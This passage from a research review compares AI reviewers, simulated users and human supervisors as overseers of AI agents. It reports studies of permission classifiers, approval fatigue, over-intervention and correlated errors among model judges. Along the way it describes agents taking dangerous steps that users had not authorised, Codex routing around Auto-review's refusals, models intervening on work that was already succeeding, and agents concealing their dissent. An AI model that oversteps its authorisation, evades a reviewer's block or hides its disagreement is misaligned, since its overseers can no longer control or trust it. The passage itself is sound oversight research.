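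*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found a similar excess of politeness when comparing a GPT-4o simulator with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on 18 of the retail tasks. Polite words appeared in 39.2 percent of the simulator's messages and 19.9 percent of people's. The simulator overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on the hardest ones.

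These errors were larger for some groups. The agent's success rate with simulated users differed from its rate with speakers of Standard American English by an average of 11.7 percentage points, and from its rate with speakers of African American Vernacular English by 20.3 points. The simulations also underrepresented failures caused by users. In 45 failed conversations of each kind, the researchers traced 62.2 percent of the failures with people to the user alone, often because of a misunderstanding, compared with 40 percent of the failures with simulators.

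Both studies asked people to play a customer, so nobody lost money or a real booking. Zhou and colleagues also detected frustration and accusations by matching words, without checking whether the message followed an error by the agent. Their figures describe how people and simulators talk during a task, and are only indirect evidence of how often they object to a mistake.

Real purchases provide stronger evidence. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) uses conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, some of whom went on to pay. Chen gave a simulator each conversation up to a certain point and had it write the customer's next message. Another model then classified the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying.

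The simulator was accurate for customers who eventually bought. For those who did not, 25.1 percent of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5 percent of the simulated ones. The simulator replaced much of the missing resistance with deliberation, which rose from 21.9 percent of real messages to 40.1 percent of simulated ones. Real customers said they were busy and stopped replying, while simulated ones asked about the price. Chen found a similar bias in another company's simulator.

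This loss differs from the loss of minority answers in surveys. Most customers in the data did not buy, so the simulator was not merely copying the majority's decision. Chen suggests that instruction tuning rewards models for being helpful and engaged, which makes it harder for them to imitate someone who is losing interest. That tendency could weaken even objections that most people share.

### Making simulators less cooperative

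Chen tried the obvious remedy of telling the simulator that customers could be uninterested, impatient or unwilling to answer. This reduced the average bias to about a fifth of its former size, but the gap between buyers and non-buyers barely changed because the simulator now made the eventual buyers too reluctant. It added resistance without assigning it to the right customers, much as the prompted models in CowCorpus intervened at the wrong steps.

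Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back, and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the 11 percent among people on the same tasks. But emotional messages also became rarer, falling from 1.3 to 0.7 percent, and the simulator expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did. Its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a scale of 0 to 100.

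Using real conversations seems to work better. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes Persona Policies, a method in which a program generates instructions for many different simulated customers. A language model repeatedly revises the program. Selection favours versions that produce conversations a classifier rates as humanlike and that cover the range of behaviour found among real people. One resulting instruction was to answer only one of the agent's questions at a time.

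In the retail tasks, the match between the simulators' reactions to errors and people's rose from 23.3 to 76.4 percent. Human judges who read the conversations took these simulated customers for people 80.4 percent of the time, about as often as they recognised real people, compared with 46.5 percent for ordinary simulators. However, when the researchers combined the retail and airline tasks, the match on error reactions rose only from 54.4 to 54.8 percent.

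The researchers also trained one agent partly on conversations with these customers and another only on conversations with ordinary simulators. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the first agent completed 36.4 percent of tasks and the second 29.5 percent. People reported unwanted actions in 10.2 percent of the first agent's chats and 18.6 percent of the second's. Training with more realistic resistance can therefore make an agent behave better with real people.

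*TRACER* (2026) takes a more direct approach by training a small model on real customer-service conversations. Like real customers, the trained model gave out information a little at a time, while the larger Gemini and Doubao models tended to offer too much at once. Both methods need records of real people in the same kind of situation, which a developer may not have when simulating resistance to a new and dangerous action.

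### Simulators that object at the wrong moments

Some newer simulators push back more often than people do. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user said. Simulators wrote the user's next message, and another model judged whether each real or simulated message disputed the assistant's reply or insisted on the user's position. The table gives the share of messages that did either, counting only users who replied.

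| Who replied | After a challenge | After an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Real users pushed back more than twice as often when the assistant disagreed with them as when it agreed, while Luna pushed back equally often in both cases. The Claude models, which Huang tested on only 200 conversations, responded to disagreement more like people, although Sonnet and Opus objected far too often. These results contradict any general claim that simulators suppress objections.

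Luna's pushback depended mainly on whether the assistant was wrong. After the assistant endorsed a claim, Luna pushed back 16.2 percent of the time when a judging model considered the claim correct and 58.1 percent of the time when it considered the claim incorrect. Real users pushed back 7.2 and 12.2 percent of the time, respectively. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed with part of the argument. The real user repeated the claim, but Luna, playing that user, explained why it was mistaken.

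That reply failed as a simulation of the user, but it was a better check on the assistant than the real user's reply. Luna was behaving like an AI reviewer, a stand-in that can object more often than people do. However, the judging model came from the same family as Luna, so the two may make the same mistakes about which claims are correct.

Showing Luna examples of how real users had replied in similar situations brought its overall rate of pushback closer to theirs, but it still responded the same way to challenges and endorsements. Huang then told Luna to use only knowledge that the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. These instructions made its pattern of pushback more realistic, but they also removed some of its correct objections. Luna disputed 41.3 percent of incorrect endorsements, down from 56.6 percent.

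## AI reviewers compared with human supervisors

An AI reviewer judges each case for itself, so whatever makes simulators drop minority answers and imitators drop interventions may not affect it. In the largest direct comparison so far, an AI reviewer stopped dangerous commands far more often than people did. This is the strongest evidence against the argument that automated oversight loses critical objections. Other experiments show that models can object often but to the wrong things or at the wrong moment.

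### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic published the comparison in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

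The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode's classifier, the model that approves or blocks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed 6 that they had blocked.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
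| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Replacing these testers with the classifier would therefore have lost 6 objections that the testers raised and added 800 that they did not. Keeping a tester as a second check would have helped little, since the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through.

People also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

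This decline is a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve because they have approved so much. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of plans, so they can evidently be critical when a request seems worth reading. Many also avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and in June 2026 almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt.

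The study supports only limited generalisation. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result supported a decision it wanted to make. The testers were not risking their own code or data, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. The study also measured only sensitivity. A reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent, so the 89 percent means little without a false alarm rate from another source.

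The danger was also one that informed people would agree on. The study therefore tested rare-case objections, which even an overseer that always gave the majority verdict could raise. It provides no evidence about minority objections.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This fits the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have given their agents different work.

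### Approval fatigue in other studies

Researchers with no stake in auto mode have found similar habits. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Sixty-four percent said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. For individual kinds of action, the share ranged from 21 percent for reading sensitive files, such as those containing passwords, to 36 percent for using the internet or connected services.

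Developers who reviewed code carefully were not much more careful about actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61 percent still often approved some kind of action without a close look. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often did this, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. These figures rely on people's own accounts of their habits, and many may not notice how little they read.

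*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) instead used records of behaviour, covering 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9 percent of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth. Over the same span, their comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

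Approvals may have risen because the agents' code improved, and the researchers had no direct measure of its quality. But reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which suggests that they were checking less. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell during the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. Even at the end, they approved fewer than half of the agents' submissions, far below the 97 percent of permission prompts that Claude Code's users approve.

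People do much better in some settings. In Yan's experiment, 34 participants allowed or denied each of 18 actions in a simulated day. They blocked 59.6 percent of the actions that went beyond the user's request and refused only about 6 percent of the necessary ones. The descriptions were in plain language, the session took about ten minutes, and 7 of the 18 actions were out of bounds, so participants did not have to stay alert through dozens of harmless requests. Some of the actions they let through were fairly harmless. For example, 30 of the 34 allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, which the user had not asked for but might well have welcomed.

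Another 44 participants had an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5, which let some actions run and flagged the rest for the person to decide. It flagged all seven actions that went beyond the request and 3 of the 11 necessary ones. Participants still approved 46 percent of the overreaching actions, so the reviewer and participants together blocked 53.9 percent, slightly less than people who decided everything themselves. The reviewer judged each action only once, so flagging all seven is weak evidence about its sensitivity in general.

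### How often auto mode and Auto-review miss a danger

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for their reviewers. In the post that introduced auto mode, Anthropic reported that its classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, in which an agent trying to help took a dangerous step that the user had not authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees.

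The classifier has two stages. A quick first check errs toward blocking, and a slower second check reasons about whatever the first one flags before deciding. The errors at each stage show how a developer can give up sensitivity to avoid interruptions.

| | Overeager actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Both checks | 17% | 0.4% |

On ordinary traffic, the second check removes about 810 false alarms per 10,000 actions. It also withdraws about a tenth of the correct objections. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistook something the user said earlier for consent. Those misses resulted from this reasoning error rather than a pull toward majority opinion.

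Trębacz and colleagues studied Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox. They reported that OpenAI's Auto-review approved 99.1 percent of the requests that OpenAI's own staff had approved. This figure measures how rarely Auto-review blocks actions that people approve, but it doesn't show whether Auto-review refuses what a person would refuse. Real traffic contains too few dangerous actions to measure that, so they wrote artificial cases of overeager behaviour, such as moving data somewhere the user had not intended. Auto-review denied 90.3 percent of them.

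An overseer can approve nearly everything and still be sensitive to danger. Auto-review objects to about 1 percent of the requests it reviews, while Claude Code's users reject 3 percent. Yet the testers in Anthropic's study caught fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. The products and tests differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the two companies' reviewers, but they show why a low rate of objection is poor evidence that an overseer fails to object when it should.

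### Limits that the user never stated

A user who asks an agent to clean up files knows whose files they meant, but an AI reviewer can only infer this from the request and the rest of the record. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of auto mode, found a much higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous requests than Anthropic had reported for its own traffic.

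In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated why reviewers do so badly on such requests. They ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on tasks such as deleting old files or cancelling jobs. In one task, the user asked the agent to remove stale files from certain experiments without saying whose files it could delete. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the agent proposed deleting someone else's and the reviewer approved.

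Across these tasks, the three reviewers approved 54 to 93 percent of the actions that the answer key ruled out. However, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added one sentence stating the limits to each request and had the reviewers judge the same recorded actions again.

| Reviewer | Forbidden actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Forbidden actions blocked, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
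|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 33% | 42% | 92% | 2% |
| Codex | 8% | 10% | 74–80% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 20% | 29% | 80% | 2% |

With the original requests, all three reviewers blocked a smaller share of the forbidden actions than of the permitted ones. Their objections had almost no connection with what the user wanted. When the limits were stated, they caught most of the forbidden actions and raised far fewer false alarms.

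Using a stronger model did not make up for the missing sentence. For Codex and Qwen Code, the stronger model caught no more of the forbidden actions. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model declined to give a reasoned verdict, which the product treats as a block. In a separate set of 224 permitted actions, its false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

The study didn't test people on the same cases, so it doesn't show how many of these objections a human supervisor would have raised. The person who made the request could raise them after reading the prompt, because that person knows what they meant. Replacing the user with an AI reviewer could therefore lose this kind of objection. Users can prevent much of this loss by stating their limits in advance, but only for limits they think of. The sentences the study added to state these limits came from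 the answer key and were complete, which users' own instructions seldom will be.

### Teachers who step in too soon

*AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller comparison of when people and models choose to intervene. Fifty people and four AI models taught a student, a small language model, on 30 brain teasers. Half of the people saw the student's written reasoning 50 characters at a time, and at each point could wait or step in with a message. The other half read the whole attempt before deciding whether and where they would have intervened. The models did both, and when they read the whole attempt they also learned whether the student's answer was right.

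When the models and people watched the student's reasoning unfold, the models intervened in 94 percent of episodes and people in 74 percent. On average, the models intervened after 24 percent of the reasoning, while people intervened after 74 percent.

The student would have solved six of the puzzles without help. The published rates for those six allow a rough estimate of how often teachers intervened on the other 24, assuming each puzzle came up equally often.

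| Teacher | Intervened when the student would have failed | Intervened when the student would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Models, watching live | about 99% | 72% |
| People, watching live | about 83% | 37% |
| Models, after the whole attempt | about 89% | 0% |
| People, after the whole attempt | about 89% | 40% |

When the models watched live, they missed almost no failing students, but they also interrupted most of the successful ones. Much of this happened because they intervened too early. In a larger test on 1,500 mathematics, programming and puzzle problems, two of the four models usually intervened before they had seen 100 characters, when there was hardly anything to judge. Telling models to intervene only if truly necessary made little difference.

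Once they had seen everything, models and people helped failing students equally often, and the models left every successful student alone. People sometimes messaged successful students, partly because some used their message to praise a right answer or point out a mistake along the way. Some interventions were therefore encouragement rather than objections, and the worst result of a missed one was a wrong answer to a riddle. Even so, the results contradict any general claim that models are reluctant to step in. They also suggest that a live reviewer's false alarms depend heavily on how much it has seen before it must decide.

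### Objecting in time to prevent damage

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) directly measured whether runs that were going wrong went better after a supervisor stepped in. Small AI agents did office work for a simulated online shop, such as refunding late orders or handling a product recall. Five models supervised the recorded runs, and one of them had also produced some of those runs as an agent. Before every irreversible step, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor could allow the step or replace it with a different action. It could intervene only once per run and was not told how the run would end.

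The simulation then returned to the moment of the intervention. The agent continued five times from the supervisor's action and five times from its own original action. The difference in success rate between the two sets measured the effect of the intervention. To get a net score, the researchers averaged this effect over all 87 runs and subtracted 5 points for each interruption.

| Supervisor | Intervened in runs heading for failure | Intervened in runs heading for success | Gain in success on failing runs, in points | Net score |
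|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 | 45.5 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 43.5 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 | 35.5 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 | 32.9 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 30.6 | 18.1 |

All five supervisors had nearly perfect sensitivity, but the best of them raised the success rate of failing runs by less than half. GPT-6.1 Sol raised it least, although it intervened in every failing run. It tended to step in early and have the agent look something up. The agent then made the later decision itself and could repeat its mistake. When Sol instead read the complete failed runs, knowing they had failed, and chose one action to change, its gain on the same 62 runs was 45.2 points. Sol could often find the decisive mistake afterwards but was worse at recognising it as it happened.

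More than two-thirds of these runs were heading for failure, far more than an overseer would normally see, and no people took part for comparison. A supervisor had about 17 chances to intervene in each run, so its false alarm rate per action was much lower than the per-run rates in the table. However, the experiment separates whether the reviewer objects from whether its objection does any good, which most studies of AI reviewers combine.

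### When intervening helps

Interventions can also spoil work that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a simple condition for when they do more good than harm. Let p be the share of tasks that fail when nobody intervenes (earlier, p stood for the share of people who would object). Let r be the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. The change in the success rate is:

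p × r − (1 − p) × d

This is positive when:

p > d / (r + d)

The researchers trained a small model, called a critic, to predict from an agent's steps whether it would fail. Given one example from a failing run and one from a successful run, the critic rated the failing one riskier about 94 percent of the time. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

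With the critic, the agent MiniMax-M2.1's success rate on questions that require combining facts from several documents fell from 64 percent to between 35 and 39 percent. The agent handled interruptions so poorly that even well-founded ones did more harm than good.

On simulated household tasks, another agent, Qwen-3-8B, failed so often that there was little to spoil. In a trial of 50 tasks, interventions rescued about 12 percent of its failures and ruined about 56 percent of its successes. The threshold was therefore:

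0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56) ≈ 82 percent

The agent failed about 89 percent of the time, so the condition predicted a small benefit. In the full test, the best-supported gain was 2.8 percentage points.

Dangerous commands are much rarer than failed household tasks, which might seem to rule out intervening. But this condition treats every failure and every spoiled success as equally costly. With L and C again standing for the losses from the harm and from an interruption, intervening is worthwhile when:

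p / (1 − p) > (d × C) / (r × L)

In Anthropic's early figures, for example, auto mode stopped 83 percent of overeager actions (r) and blocked 0.4 percent of harmless ones (d). At those rates, if the harm is 1,000 times as bad as an interruption, the reviewer is worth having if more than about one action in 200,000 is dangerous. The real threshold may be lower, because a blocked agent often finds another way to do the job. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex does so after more than half of Auto-review's refusals.

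The same calculation applies to auto mode's second check. Without it, auto mode would catch another 10.4 percent of dangerous actions but block another 8.1 percent of harmless ones. If harm is again treated as 1,000 times as bad as an interruption, the first check alone would be better if more than about one action in 1,300 were dangerous. The second check therefore makes sense for routine programming, but could be a mistake on a company's live systems, where dangerous actions are likely to be more common and the harm much greater.

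### Which people to compare with

The comparison between AI reviewers and people depends on who the people are and what state they are in. The testers in Anthropic's study caught 13.6 percent of dangers overall, and only about 5 percent late in a session. Yan's participants caught 59.6 percent of much milder dangers. An expert who read every command closely would presumably catch far more, but no study here tested one.

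As a rough calculation, suppose a person recognises 95 percent of the dangerous commands they read and approves any prompts they don't read. They would have to read about 94 percent of their prompts to match auto mode's 89 percent. The testers' 13.6 percent corresponds to reading about one prompt in seven.

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it said the change was arguably a step backward for someone who carefully approves every action. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

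Careful supervisors may not stay careful, though. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities that oversight needs. They draw on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when something goes wrong. They want developers to add deliberate pauses and displays that help people follow what an agent is doing, and employers to rotate reviewers and keep their skills in use. If they are right, an organisation that chooses human supervisors over an AI reviewer will also have to pay for and maintain the conditions that keep them attentive.

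A developer deciding whether to replace ordinary permission prompts should therefore compare the AI reviewer with people as they actually behave, tired and distracted. For clear dangers, the evidence favours the AI reviewer by a wide margin, although single AI judges can be lenient in other kinds of work. Where an organisation can arrange careful human review, for example of the few changes that could destroy its data, it should compare the AI reviewer with people who have the time and context to judge each case.

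A reviewer's missed objections should also be counted against what an attentive person would have stopped, because a comparison with inattentive people hides the mistakes they share with the reviewer. In Anthropic's study, the classifier missed 6 dangerous commands that the testers stopped and 110 that the testers also missed. A comparison with the testers counts only the 6, while a comparison with someone who recognised every dangerous command counts all 116. By that second standard, the testers missed 910.

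## Panels of models and the lone dissenter

A developer who worries that one AI reviewer will miss an objection can ask several models and combine their verdicts. If one of them notices the problem, the panel might catch an objection that a single reviewer would miss, and the fourth premise would be false. That depends on whether the models miss different things and on how the panel treats an objection that only one model raises.

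### Fourteen lenient judges

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, tested 14 models as judges of comments that models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Each judge saw the assignment, the student's program, a corrected version and the test results, then labelled every comment valid or invalid. Human experts checked the comments from six of the models and found about 7.5 percent invalid, because they gave wrong advice or referred to code the student hadn't written.

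Most judges accepted over 96 percent of the valid comments but caught under 25 percent of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5 percent, but it also rejected 16.2 percent of the valid ones, more than any other judge.

Jain and colleagues call this leniency an agreeableness bias. The figures alone don't show whether the judges were reluctant to object or missed the mistakes. A wrong hint about a loop is harder to spot than a command that deletes a database, which may be why auto mode's classifier did much better on dangerous commands. The judges are models from 2025 or earlier.

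Majority voting made little difference, with the panel catching 19.2 percent of the invalid comments. Under a minority veto, in which any four of the 14 judges could reject a comment, it caught 30.9 percent and still accepted 95.5 percent of the valid ones. The table compares these results with a calculation for 14 judges that each catch 25 percent of invalid comments and err independently.

| Rule for rejecting a comment | Invalid comments caught | Caught if the judges erred independently |
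|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 8 of 14 accept it | 19.2% | 4% |
| Any 4 of 14 reject it | 30.9% | 48% |
| Any 1 of 14 rejects it | 74% | 98% |

A veto helps because lenient judges seldom object in large numbers, even to a real mistake. But the real judges tended to notice and miss the same mistakes. This helped the majority vote, since most judges caught the obvious mistakes, but hurt the veto, since hardly any caught the subtle ones. All 14 judges missed the same 26 percent of the invalid comments, so no voting rule could have caught more than 74 percent.

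Letting a single judge reject a comment would also have rejected many more valid comments. The 14 judges unanimously accepted only 58 percent of the valid comments, so this rule could have rejected up to 42 percent of them, though in some of those cases a judge may have given no usable answer. Per 1,000 comments, lowering the threshold for rejection from four votes to one would catch about 32 more invalid comments and reject up to 347 more valid ones. The change is worthwhile if missing an invalid comment is more than about 11 times as bad as rejecting a valid one.

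Jain and colleagues chose four votes because, judged against the human labels, that rule best estimated what share of each model's comments was valid. A developer trying to stop rare disasters has a different goal and could reasonably accept far more false alarms.

### How many opinions a panel contains

The overlap between judges' errors determines how much a larger panel can help. Suppose each of n judges makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ. The variance of the panel's average error is:

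σ²/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

An average of m independent judges would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A panel of n judges is worth n independent votes if the judges' errors are unrelated, but only one vote if their errors are identical. As the panel grows, its effective number of votes approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors, so each additional judge adds less.

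Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, estimated that the correlation between repeated answers from the same model ranged from 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models and from 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models. Using the majority of five answers instead of a single answer raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 percent.

Different models make less similar mistakes, but the overlap is still large. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. The table applies the formula to panels of nine.

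| Panel of nine | Correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers from a Qwen3 model | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Repeated answers from a MiniMax model | 0.69 | 1.4 |
| Nine different models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Independent judges | 0 | 9 |

Kohli's panel of nine models was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best member was right 71.8 percent of the time. On the 319 sentence pairs where all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent for independent judges of the same accuracy. Asking the models to reason in writing first raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46. People's errors also overlap, but less. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset.

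Using models from different developers may help somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, and estimates that its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Kohli found a much smaller difference between same-family and cross-family pairs, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers.

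The number of effective votes describes the panel's average, not the chance that at least one member objects. Yang and colleagues closely predicted their panels' accuracy with a beta-binomial model, which allows some cases to be harder than others for every judge. The same model can be applied to the earlier panel of 20, in which each member had a 10 percent chance of objecting to a slur. A correlation of 0.39 lowers the chance of at least one objection from 88 percent to about 38 percent, and a correlation of 0.95 lowers it to about 12 percent, barely above the 10 percent chance for a single member.

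These studies mostly measured mistakes on questions with an accepted answer. Kohli counted any departure from the human majority as an error. The results are therefore better evidence about objections that most informed people would share than about minority objections.

### Agents that hear one another

Judges who see each other's views can also influence one another. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026), six models judged whether content was safe, then judged it again after reading a message from six invented peers. The peers either abstained or all gave the same wrong label.

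When the peers called harmless content unsafe, the panel's majority flagged all of it, up from 43 percent when the peers abstained. When the peers called harmful content safe, the panel's rate of missed harm rose only from 6.3 to 7.7 percent. Across three of the datasets, the models gave in to about 75 percent of pushes toward "unsafe" but only 17 percent of pushes toward "safe". Social pressure therefore produced far more false objections than it suppressed valid ones. All six models were fairly small open models, and commercial models varied widely in a further test.

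Agents give in more readily on some other questions. In one test in *Not Just RLHF* (2026), a model adopted the wrong answer of three unanimous peers about 76 percent of the time. The rate fell to about 5 percent when one of the three gave the right answer instead, and to about 13 percent even when a peer stated the right answer without any argument. A lone dissenter can evidently make others more willing to disagree, even when outvoted.

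But an agent may keep its disagreement to itself. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of models that had switched to the majority's answer. The models still represented a fact that led to their original answer, although this doesn't show that they believed it. A record of the discussion would list such an agent as agreeing.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, give a condition for when discussion can overturn a wrong majority. Let c be the rate at which agents withhold dissent, γ the net rate at which they correct themselves toward the right answer, and a the rate at which they come to hold an answer they have merely stated. Discussion can succeed only if:

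c < γ / (γ + a)

For example, if γ is 0.1 and a is 0.3, agents must withhold dissent less than 25 percent of the time. Instructing agents not to withhold dissent made discussion more useful.

### A chair who hears one specific objection

In many systems, one senior agent reads the other agents' reports and decides. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RI-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether such an agent judges the arguments on their merits or follows the majority.

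The main experiment used 118 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews and decisions. The conference had accepted 58 and rejected 60. For each paper, the researchers had a model write four reviews. Three were generic enough to apply to many papers and argued against the conference's real decision. The fourth argued for it and cited specific parts of the paper. One agent, the area chair, read the paper, the reviews and the authors' reply, and made a recommendation. A second agent, the program chair, read the same material and the recommendation, and made the final decision.

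The researchers ran this with eight models. One version of the prompt gave only the role and the task. Another also listed the chair's duties, such as judging arguments by their evidence and engaging with substantive minority concerns. The last two columns of the table come from a separate test with witness evidence.

| Model | Followed the generic majority | Same, with duties listed | Cited claims that lost both limitations | Same, with duties listed |
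|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20% | 19% | 20% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38% | 29% | 48% | 29% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 43% | 23% | 65% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 47% | 30% | 44% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50% | 36% | 45% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% | 34% | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66% | 27% | 60% | 61% |
| GLM-5.3 | 71% | 33% | 57% | 34% |
| All eight | 48% | 28% | 47% | 33% |

A chair may side with the majority because it agrees with it. To check this, Xie and colleagues had the models decide from the paper alone. The models disagreed with the conference's decision 31 percent of the time, so the reviews account for only about 17 of the 48 percentage points. That difference was zero for Claude Opus 5 and 47 points for GLM-5.3. With the duties listed, the chairs followed the generic majority slightly less often than they would have from reading the papers alone.

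Removing every numerical score from the reviews barely changed the results, so the chairs were responding to the opinions in the text. When two specific reviews faced two generic ones, the chairs leaned toward the specific side. But as the generic majority grew, it outweighed the better argument. In a smaller test with 30 papers and four models, chairs followed the generic side 28 percent of the time when it outnumbered the specific side 2 to 1, 53 percent at 3 to 1, and 62 percent at 4 to 1.

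On papers the conference had rejected, three vague reviewers wanted to accept and one gave specific reasons not to. This is the closest case to a lost objection, and the chairs accepted these papers 46 percent of the time. On papers the conference had accepted, where the vague majority was negative, the chairs sided with the majority 50 percent of the time. They overruled a lone defender about as often as a lone critic, so they were not generally inclined to approve papers.

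The second chair was a weak safeguard. Its decision matched the first chair's recommendation in 933 of 944 cases, and in 891 of 939 even when it was prompted to override a recommendation based only on a vote count. Both chairs were the same model, so they probably had the same tendencies.

Listing the duties also lowered the chairs' agreement with the specific reviews, from 99 to 91 percent, when those reviews were in the majority and supported the conference's decision. Some of the chairs' added independence was therefore probably misplaced, although a conference's decision doesn't prove a paper's quality.

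Chairs did far better when they could check a claim. In another part of RI-Bench, an agent acting as a judge read arguments that misstated a fact about the case's history, such as the lower court's decision, but the record contained the correct fact. Only 2.9 percent of rulings repeated the error, though the models may have remembered some of these real Supreme Court cases.

### Warnings that disappear from summaries

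A chair can also leave a warning out of its report. Xie and colleagues had models write reports on 120 real inquiries by UK parliamentary committees. They edited one important claim from each of two witnesses to include two limitations, such as a small sample or a restriction to one region. Depending on the model, the reports omitted both limitations from 20 to 65 percent of the edited claims they cited.

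These percentages are better for comparing models than for measuring the true rate of loss. Three people who labelled a sample of the reports disagreed about what counted as dropping a limitation, and their estimates ranged from 14 to 85 percent. Their majority vote and a model's labels both gave 47 percent.

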